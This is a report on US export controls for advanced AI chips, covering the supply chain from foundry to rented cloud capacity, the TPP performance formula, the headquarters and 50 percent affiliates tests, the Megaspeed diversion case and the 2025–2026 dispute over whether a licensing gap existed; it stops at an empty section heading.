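# Headquarters rules, customer checks and end-use verification in AI chip exports: can they stop indirect purchases?

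## How AI chips reach their users and which export rules apply

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. In this report, "covered chip" means a chip subject to these controls or a server containing one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and publishes them in the Export Administration Regulations. In the first rule of the current series, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to monitor its citizens.

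At first the rules limited what companies could ship to China. Since November 2023, a seller has also needed a license to supply a buyer in any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and the two dozen or so countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations list as Country Group D:5. That group includes China (with Hong Kong) and Russia.

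A company that cannot buy AI chips openly can buy them through a distributor, or through a front company that hides who it is buying for. It can also rent time on chips that someone else owns. Whether a headquarters rule can stop any of this depends largely on how much each seller in a long chain of sales can find out about the next buyer.

### One server, from design to rental

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for example, starts with Nvidia's design for the chip. Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Nvidia first sends the design to a foundry, a contract factory that makes the circuits on silicon wafers.

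The foundry holds the design, so it can judge roughly how powerful the chip will be. It also knows which company placed the order, but it may not know whom that company is designing for. A Chinese company could therefore get advanced computing power by designing a chip itself and having a foundry outside China make it, a route listed by the National Law Review (2026), a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule for foundries and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips are covered, and the foundry has to overcome that presumption. Originally, it could do so through an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or an "authorized" designer who met set criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS narrowed these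 options in November 2026. Foundries and packagers now need a license, anywhere in the world, to hand over certain advanced chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers from some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorized.

At the packaging stage, a company joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of that memory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that memory makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The packager knows whose chip it is packaging but has little reason to know who will use it.

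The chip can then go to several kinds of direct customer. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its filing for fiscal 2026, lists distributors, server makers, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators, among others. Anyone who buys from these is an indirect customer, and Nvidia's published information about indirect customers is partly based on estimates. It estimates that 76 percent of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from end customers in the United States and Europe. This is an accounting estimate, and Nvidia's sales staff presumably know many of the largest final buyers by name. Still, it is a sign that even the company that designed the chip knows much less about who buys it after the first sale.

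The server maker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), builds the eight chips into a machine with ordinary processors and networking parts. It knows the name on the purchase order, the delivery address and what the buyer has said about the intended use. If the buyer is a data center operator, the server maker can ask to see the building. If the buyer is a distributor, the server maker may know only what the distributor says about the final customer, and the distributor can lose a sale by asking that customer awkward questions. A freight forwarder, which the regulations call an intermediate consignee, may handle the crates in transit and may have seen little more than an address and a packing list.

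Then the data center operator installs the server and rents it out. The operator knows who pays the bill and how many chips the customer uses, but it is harder to tell whether the customer is working for itself, since a customer can resell its capacity or train a model for another company. Nvidia usually has no contract with that customer, and it may not have one with the operator either if the server was sold through a server maker and a distributor. BIS did not spell out until November 2026 that sellers should collect the operator's checks on its own customers.

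The government does not see the whole chain either. According to CSIS, BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so the controls depend largely on exporters' compliance departments. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and other Chinese firms had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive exporters into supplying American equipment and components. That account comes from unnamed sources and concerns chipmaking equipment, but sellers of AI servers face the same difficulty.

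### What the law calls each step

The Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is chiefly an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as when a server maker ships a server from California to a distributor in Singapore. A reexport is a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, such as when the distributor later sells the server to a buyer in Malaysia and sends it there. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, such as when the Malaysian buyer sells the server to the company next door. This can happen without the server being moved. If a seller ships from the United States to Malaysia by way of Singapore, the law treats the shipment as an export to Malaysia.

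Many servers never enter the United States. US law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims jurisdiction over certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry, relies heavily on American equipment, so in 2020 the United States was able to stop it from making chips that Huawei had designed. In 2023 BIS extended the rule to covered chips bound for companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever those companies take delivery (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023).

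Renting computing capacity fits none of the three definitions well. BIS used to advise that a company providing this capacity ships nothing to the user and so is not subject to the regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that position with the newest rule.

A license is permission for a transaction from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), given on application. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations, which a seller can use without applying if the transaction meets the conditions. These conditions vary between exceptions. For less sensitive chips, sellers must notify BIS before they use the Notified Advanced Computing exception, but not before they use Advanced Computing Authorized.

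When no exception applies, the outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Most "bans" on chip sales work this way in practice. The other policies are a presumption of approval and case-by-case review, in which officials start with no presumption either way.

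These distinctions can change how an export application for the same chip is reviewed. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to export Nvidia's H200 from the United States to a user in China gets case-by-case review if the applicant meets a list of conditions. Applications to ship the chip to China from a third country, or to sell it to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside the restricted countries, still face a presumption of denial.

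Many duties apply only to a seller who has "knowledge." The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be so. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A sales manager who hears that the crates are going on to Shenzhen and decides not to ask more has knowledge in this sense. But if the manager asks sensible questions and gets convincing false answers, he or she may not have knowledge, which is one reason front companies are useful for indirect purchases.

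### Measuring a chip

BIS decides whether a chip is covered mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Manufacturers' datasheets usually list 2 × MacTOPS as trillions of operations per second, so a compliance officer can multiply that figure by the bit length.

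For the H100 the datasheet rate is about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The threshold is 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Many chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the seller must use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. Different bit lengths often give the same result: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS counts only the dense rate.

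A second test covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets that threshold if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. BIS added this test to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a few forbidden ones.

BIS measures quantities of chips by aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. The eight-chip server has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. Counting chips alone would be misleading because newer ones are much more powerful. National Law Review puts the TPP of Nvidia's B300 at about 54,000, roughly 3.4 times that of the H100. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just under the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

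### Controls by destination, end user and end use

A license requirement can depend on where the server is going, who will receive it, or what it is for. Under a control by destination, the server maker needs a license to ship covered chips to Shanghai, whoever the buyer is. If the order is going to Osaka, its destination alone does not trigger the requirement, because Japan is not among the countries for which covered chips need a license. The seller can apply this control with little more than a shipping address, provided the address is true.

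Suppose the Osaka buyer is a subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shanghai. The destination is still Japan, but the seller now needs a license because of the headquarters test. This is a control by end user, so the seller has to find out who owns the buyer, perhaps through several layers of companies in several countries. The US government's Entity List is also a control by end user. Exporters need a license to supply the organizations on it, and the government usually refuses. This control is easier to apply because the names are public.

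In a third case, a Japanese buyer with Japanese owners plans to rent most of its computing power to companies from Shanghai. An end-use control, such as the November 2026 rule on remote access, can still require a license. The seller must then learn about the buyer's plans and customers, and some of those customers may not exist yet at the time of the sale.

Lawyers do not always classify these controls the same way. Holland & Knight calls one version of the headquarters test an end-use control because the regulations put it in a section on end uses, although it depends on who the buyer is. One sale can also fall under more than one control. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has been covered by the headquarters test since 2023, and since November 2026 exports to Malaysia have also generally needed a license because of the destination.

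### The rules by date

- **October 2022:** BIS issues its first controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, together with controls on supercomputer uses.
- **November 2023:** The headquarters test and the TPP formula take effect on November 17. BIS also extends the destination controls to the other countries under a US arms embargo and to further countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.
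- **January 2025:** BIS issues its due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which sets a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. The compliance date for most of the latter is May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) recounts.
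- **January 2026:** BIS moves exports of the H200 and comparable chips from the United States to users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, effective January 15.
- **May 2026:** BIS issues guidance on sales to subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in restricted countries.
- **November 2026:** The rule on remote access takes effect on November 19. It also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

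Anyone checking a sale under these rules needs to find out who owns the buyer, who holds the hardware, and who uses the computing power. These can be three different companies in three different countries, and each can change after the sale without the others changing. For example, a new shareholder can take over the buyer, or an operator can replace all its customers, without any hardware being moved.

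## Deciding which companies count as headquartered in a restricted country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the headquarters test in an October 2023 rule. The rule required a license when a seller had "knowledge," at the time of the sale, that covered chips were going to a company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This applies however many companies are between the buyer and that parent. If a Shenzhen company owns a Hong Kong holding company, which owns a Dutch one, which owns the buyer in Singapore, the seller still needs a license.

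Under the October 2022 controls, a seller could generally ship a server to a Chinese company's data center in Frankfurt without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad and training their AI models there. In its summary of the 2023 rules, BIS wrote that it aimed to keep such companies from "securing controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches."

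For covered chips made outside the United States, BIS applies the headquarters test to every party to the deal, so sellers have to check the purchaser, the intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user. A Japanese company buying a server for its own use could still trigger the license requirement if its freight forwarder belongs to a Chinese logistics group.

In 2023, BIS set a presumption of approval for license applications to export to countries that the controls newly covered, such as Vietnam, but it excluded buyers that meet the headquarters test. Two data centers in Hanoi could therefore apply for the same servers, and only the one that doesn't meet the test would benefit from the presumption.

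### What "headquartered" means

BIS did not define "headquartered" in the 2023 rule. It asked the public to comment on the definition and on whether sellers could get the information needed to apply it. In response, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US chip industry's trade group, asked whether BIS intended "a simple, objective test," such as place of incorporation, or a multi-part test of a company's ties to a country.

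Official guidance has not settled which companies count as headquartered in a restricted country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explain details such as how to measure the area of stacked chips, but do not define "headquartered." BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not define it either, though it confirmed, after a year of uncertainty, that BIS was still enforcing the headquarters test.

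A seller has to decide which evidence to use to determine where a company is headquartered. The registered seat, which is the address in the official company register, is easy to look up, but a company can usually change it by filing a form. The principal place of business is where the company has most of its staff, offices and operations, which takes longer to establish and is harder to fake. A seller can also ask where the senior executives work and make decisions. This is probably closest to what people usually mean by a headquarters, but outsiders often can't confirm it.

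Most companies have their registered office, chief executive and most of their staff in the same country. A buyer is harder to classify if it has a registered office and 20 salespeople in Singapore, but its chief executive and 300 engineers are in Hangzhou, China. A careful seller would treat this buyer as headquartered in China, because BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from buying through offices abroad.

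The "knowledge" requirement protects a seller who didn't know where the executives work, but it offers much less protection to one who knew and hoped that "headquartered" meant something else. A seller in that position can apply for a license or ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which is what BIS suggested in 2023 to a company with a different question about definitions.

### Incorporation, ownership and control

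A test based on place of incorporation would be the easiest to apply, because a seller could finish the check in minutes, but it would miss some of the largest Chinese companies. Alibaba and Tencent run their businesses from Hangzhou and Shenzhen, but each group's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so the test would not cover their overseas subsidiaries.

An ownership test covers a company once certain owners hold a set share of it, usually 50 percent. The test gives a clear answer when the seller knows who holds the shares. But buyers can also see how to avoid it, since an owner can sell down to 49 percent while changing little else.

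A control test depends on who can direct the company. A shareholder with 30 percent may have the right to appoint most of the board. A lender or dominant customer may be able to dictate what the company does without owning any shares. A company can't avoid this test just by transferring shares, but much of the evidence is in private contracts that a seller never sees.

For the buyer itself, the headquarters test depends on location. For the ultimate parent, it also depends on ownership or control, because the seller must first decide which company is the parent. The test does not specify what percentage of shares makes a shareholder the parent. This hardly matters when one company owns all the shares, but it can leave the parent unclear when the largest shareholder has 40 percent.

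Two Chinese server makers, Sugon and Inspur, show how companies can restructure around narrower rules. After the United States restricted Sugon in 2019, its leaders formed a new company, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. In 2023 the government put Inspur's parent company on the Entity List. One of its subsidiaries soon moved its registered address about two kilometers away, possibly to look like a separate business. The United States added Nettrix and six Inspur subsidiaries to the list only in 2025.

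A 50 percent ownership test would have covered the Inspur subsidiary if the parent still held half its shares. It would have missed Nettrix unless Sugon or another listed company owned half of it. The headquarters test covers both companies because both stayed in China. A company can avoid that test only by moving its head office or its ownership abroad, which is much harder than changing its name or address.

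### The 50 percent Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, Entity List restrictions apply automatically to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. The same ownership test applies when the owners are on the Military End-User List or are among some of the people and companies under Treasury Department sanctions. Before the rule, a subsidiary that was "legally distinct" from a listed parent did not share the parent's restrictions.

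Sellers have to add up the stakes of all listed owners. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 and 20 percent of a buyer, which together reach the 50 percent threshold. Only ownership counts, so a listed company that controls the buyer's board but owns only 40 percent does not bring the buyer under the rule. The rule does not apply to US companies, whoever owns them.

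BIS uses the Treasury Department's method for indirect stakes, as Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) explains. Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of Firm A, and Firm A owns 50 percent of Firm B. The rule covers Firm B, even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 25 percent, because Firm A is itself restricted and its whole stake in Firm B counts. If the listed company owned only 49 percent of Firm A, the rule would cover neither firm.

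BIS told sellers that they have an "affirmative duty" to find out who owns the other parties to a sale, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025). If a seller knows that a listed company has a stake but not how large it is, the seller must find out or apply for a license. A significant minority stake or a shared board member is a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping. Unlike the 2023 headquarters test, the Affiliates Rule doesn't require knowledge for a violation, and a seller's ignorance affects only the size of the penalty.

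The headquarters test applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are on a list, but only when they buy covered chips. The Affiliates Rule applies to nearly all goods under US jurisdiction, but only if a company's owners are on a list. For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule mainly adds companies that several listed owners hold together, with no single parent. It also adds subsidiaries whose listed parent is based outside the restricted countries.

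The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), and BIS has not changed the rule's content.

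BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out that the new date matches that of the trade truce, in which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The rule's return may therefore depend more on trade talks than on how many chips listed companies obtain through their affiliates.

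Lawyers also disagree about what sellers must do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring advise that sellers must still resolve doubts about ownership, a duty BIS added as Red Flag 29. But BIS suspended the rule's changes to Part 732 of the regulations, which contains the red flags, so the duty has probably lapsed formally for now. Still, a seller that ignored a listed company's large stake could have trouble explaining later why it suspected nothing.

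### Looking for ownership or control

BIS went further in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which requires a license to supply data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test. According to National Law Review, the customer checks that sellers collect from a data center must cover whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons located or headquartered in a restricted country. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

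This search is much wider than the headquarters test. The phrase sets no minimum percentage, so on its face a 5 percent stake counts as ownership. It also covers control without shares, and people as well as companies. An individual has no headquarters, so if a businessman living in Shanghai buys a Singapore cloud company, there may be no parent company to apply the headquarters test to, but the data center's check should still reveal his name.

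It is less clear what a seller must do with that name. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the license requirement in terms of headquarters and treats ownership or control as something to check. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement itself as covering customers "owned or controlled by" people or companies in restricted countries. Under Jones Day's broader reading, a seller would need a license to rent enough computing power to a Singapore company controlled by the Shanghai businessman. Under the narrower reading, the seller would still have to find out whether the company's real head office is in China, and could go ahead if it was not.

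The narrower reading better fits the quoted license requirement, which refers only to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in restricted countries. But Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) advises close scrutiny of customers with "any" ownership or control from those countries. That is sensible on either reading, because Chinese control is often the best available evidence that a company's stated headquarters is only a mailing address.

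### Five invented buyers

The table applies each test to five invented companies. All but the fourth are incorporated and have their offices in Singapore. The Affiliates Rule column assumes that the rule is back in force and that the Chinese companies named as owners are on the Entity List. The last column treats each company as a data center customer and shows whether the check required in November 2026 should find a link to a restricted country.

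| Buyer | Headquarters test | Place of incorporation | Affiliates Rule | Test of control | November 2026 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Covered | Not covered | Covered (100 percent) | Covered | Link found |
| One Chinese company holds 49 percent; a Singapore family holds 51 percent | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered, but a red flag | Depends on who appoints the board | Link found |
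| Two Chinese companies hold 30 and 25 percent; Singapore investors hold the rest | Unclear, since neither is plainly the parent | Not covered | Covered (55 percent) | Covered if the two act together | Link found |
| Company registered in Beijing that moved its head office to Singapore; its founders own it and moved too | Not covered if the move is real | Covered | Not covered | Not covered if the founders make the decisions | Possibly nothing beyond the Beijing registration |
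| Cloud company that a Chinese group sold to a private individual living in Singapore | Not covered if the company is really run from Singapore | Not covered | Not covered unless the individual is on a list | Covered if the group still directs it | Link found only if the group kept some ownership or control |

The wholly owned subsidiary is the easy case, and only the incorporation test misses it. The others can depend on small facts. If hundreds of small investors held 51 percent of the second company instead of one family, the Chinese shareholder with 49 percent would probably control every vote, and a seller would have good reason to treat that shareholder as the parent. If only one of the third company's Chinese owners were on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would not apply, because neither owner's stake, 30 or 25 percent, is enough by itself.

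A seller also can't easily tell whether a company has really moved its head office. Some companies move for ordinary business reasons, and a firm whose founders, managers and staff now live in Singapore is arguably no longer Chinese in the sense that worried BIS. But its new lease and business cards may look the same as those of a firm whose managers fly in for meetings and then go home to Beijing.

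A company sold to a private individual is the hardest to judge, because the share register would look the same whether or not the new owner is independent of the group that sold it. The owner may have paid a fair price and cut all ties with the group, or may have bought the company with the group's money, kept its engineers and promised to rent all its servers to the group.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles that last buyer. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes a New York Times investigation into the company. 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia's AI chips, including the H100, and allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Nvidia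 denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

Control of Megaspeed apparently passed to an individual, former executive Alice Huang, whom RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) describes as the controlling shareholder. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the accusation, and Reuters could not verify it.

How the headquarters test applied to Megaspeed depends on the date of each shipment. While 7Road was its ultimate parent, any shipment of covered chips after November 17, 2023 needed a license, even if it went to a building in Singapore. Once an individual controlled the company, it may have had no Chinese parent, and the test would have depended on where Megaspeed itself was headquartered. A seller that checked ownership only when it opened the account could have missed the change. But the company's past was not well hidden,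 since its aliases include "7Road International," according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Both departments publicly confirmed the investigation on November 17, 2026.

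Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement that month, it said that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that Huang left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has also hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation.

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. That standard is lower than proof that they had already done so. BIS will review license applications for all seven with a presumption of denial. Sellers no longer need to work out where Megaspeed has its headquarters, because the listing identifies it by name. But BIS had to name each of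 the six related companies too, and a new Megaspeed subsidiary would not be covered automatically while the Affiliates Rule remains suspended.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that Megaspeed's Entity List entry is weaker than it looks. BIS left out "Footnote 4," which extends the restriction to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, McGuire thinks the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. BIS says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip is made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. BIS therefore has the stronger argument on Nvidia's most powerful products,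 but the missing footnote could still matter for less powerful chips made abroad.

The delay is harder to defend. BIS listed Megaspeed about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days, demanded an explanation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also criticized the Commerce Department and asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Investigators sometimes have good reasons to avoid alerting a suspect, but during those two years a seller without Nvidia's information would have found no warning about Megaspeed on the Entity List.

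### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint about the word "headquartered" is reasonable because, without a precise definition, two honest sellers can reach different conclusions about the same buyer, and the more careful one loses the sale. One argument for leaving the term open is that a precise definition would show buyers exactly which office they need to move to get around the rule. But BIS could publish a list of factors, such as where executives work and where most employees are, without making any one of them decisive. Sellers would then know what to ask, and buyers trying to evade the rule would have to fake more information.

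A related objection is that the rules restrict companies that have done nothing wrong. The headquarters test applies equally to a Chinese video game company and a weapons laboratory. Mondaq's article on the Affiliates Rule estimates that the rule raised the number of restricted companies from over 3,000 on the two BIS lists to well into the tens of thousands. Some of the listed owners are in countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. The Semiconductor Industry Association adds that even foreign customers the rules don't cover avoid American products, because they can't fully understand the rules and fear future disruptions.

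The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues for a broad test because chips and models are easy to put to other uses. A company can train a model for a harmless purpose and the military can later benefit from it, so the buyer's good intentions aren't enough to make a sale safe. Sellers can still apply for a license, and when it issued the Affiliates Rule, BIS (2025) allowed affected affiliates to ask for changes to the relevant list entry. Both remedies take time, however, and a customer who needs servers this quarter may buy from someone else.

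Sellers also object to the cost of tracing owners. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that complying with the Affiliates Rule requires learning who ultimately owns each foreign end user. According to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025), BIS acknowledged that the rule may require more work than checking names against a list, especially when ownership is opaque. BIS replied that exporters already use the same 50 percent standard to comply with Treasury sanctions.

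That reply is more convincing for AI chips than for most goods. A company that sells cheap spare parts to thousands of foreign customers may spend more on tracing an owner than it earns from the sale. For a seller with a $2 billion customer, even a thorough investigation is a small expense. But spending more may not help if the share register is closed to outsiders, or if the registered owner is secretly holding the shares for someone else.

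## Sales to subsidiaries, abroad and inside the United States

A wholly owned subsidiary should be the easiest case for the headquarters test, because company registers often name the parent. Yet for about a year, officials and lawyers disagreed about whether sellers still needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore. Sellers don't need a license to supply such a subsidiary in California.

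### How the requirement moved

The regulations sort covered chips into a more powerful group, labeled ".a", and a less powerful group, labeled ".b". The .a group includes Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell generation of AI chips. In November 2023 BIS put the headquarters test for both groups in § 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for ".a" chips going to any country. This presumably made a separate headquarters test for those chips redundant, since a sale to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license anyway. BIS moved the requirement for ".a" chips into § 742.6 as part of the new worldwide requirement but left the requirement for ".b" chips where it was, so the later doubt concerned only the more powerful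 ".a" chips.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. By July the administration was debating whether to replace the rule, as Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

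During those 18 months, the headquarters test no longer applied to the H100 under § 744.23. Section 742.6 did cover the chip, but its worldwide requirement came from a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. Everyone understood that sales to the 45 or so countries under earlier controls still needed a license. BIS had not said whether sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country also needed one.

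An anonymous paper dated May 29, 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened," argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was no longer enforcing its 2023 license requirement for sales to overseas subsidiaries of companies based in restricted countries. The paper spread quickly through the US government, and BIS published its guidance on Sunday, May 31. BIS wrote that it had received questions about whether it was still enforcing the requirement, and that "the answer is yes." It reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule did not extend to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in restricted countries. Sellers therefore needed a license to supply these companies in "all destinations outside the United States."

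The question now matters mostly for past sales. According to WilmerHale, BIS again cited § 744.23 in the November 2026 rule as the source of the license requirement when the purchaser is headquartered in China.

### Whether there was ever a gap

BIS says there was never a gap. One of its officials told Bloomberg that any company that shipped AI chips to Chinese firms without a license violated the controls, even if it did so before the guidance. But some Trump administration officials and export control lawyers said privately that the license requirement did not take effect until BIS published its position, according to *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins, 2026).

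The best evidence for BIS comes from May 2025, before anyone had a reason to defend a position. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary from that month, lists sales to "companies worldwide if headquartered in or with a parent in China" among those that still needed a license. Another summary, Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), describes the older chip controls as unaffected. Some sellers acted accordingly and, according to Hawkins, applied for licenses to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

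The argument that there was a gap rests on the text of the regulations: BIS had removed the ".a" chips from the older section and did not put them back when it stopped enforcing the newer one. The lawyers who wrote in May 2025 that the old controls survived did not say where in the regulations the requirement remained. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing "an ambiguity" created by the rollback, which seems about right.

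On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion. It decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Taken literally, this means that the license requirement was still in force, along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. But the office can't make BIS enforce anything, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

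The anonymous paper also said that BIS had confirmed the gap to a company in a written advisory opinion in spring 2026. Such an opinion would have badly undermined BIS's position, but the paper gave no evidence for it, and the BIS official called the claim false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

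Any gap was also narrower than some headlines suggested. Nvidia and AMD have their own restrictions on sales to Chinese customers, wherever they are located. Nvidia's came in a letter from the Commerce Department, so it could not have used the gap for its own shipments. The server makers, through which most of the chips reach buyers, might have used it, but Nvidia said that these partners had always operated as though no loophole existed.

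BIS probably never meant to allow these sales, and a careful seller would have applied for a license. But BIS said nothing for a year, which would make it harder to justify penalizing a seller who read the regulations as allowing the sales. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) advises companies that relied on the broader reading to review their past sales and consider disclosing any violations. BIS's guidance refers to its procedure for voluntary disclosure.

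### What Chinese subsidiaries bought

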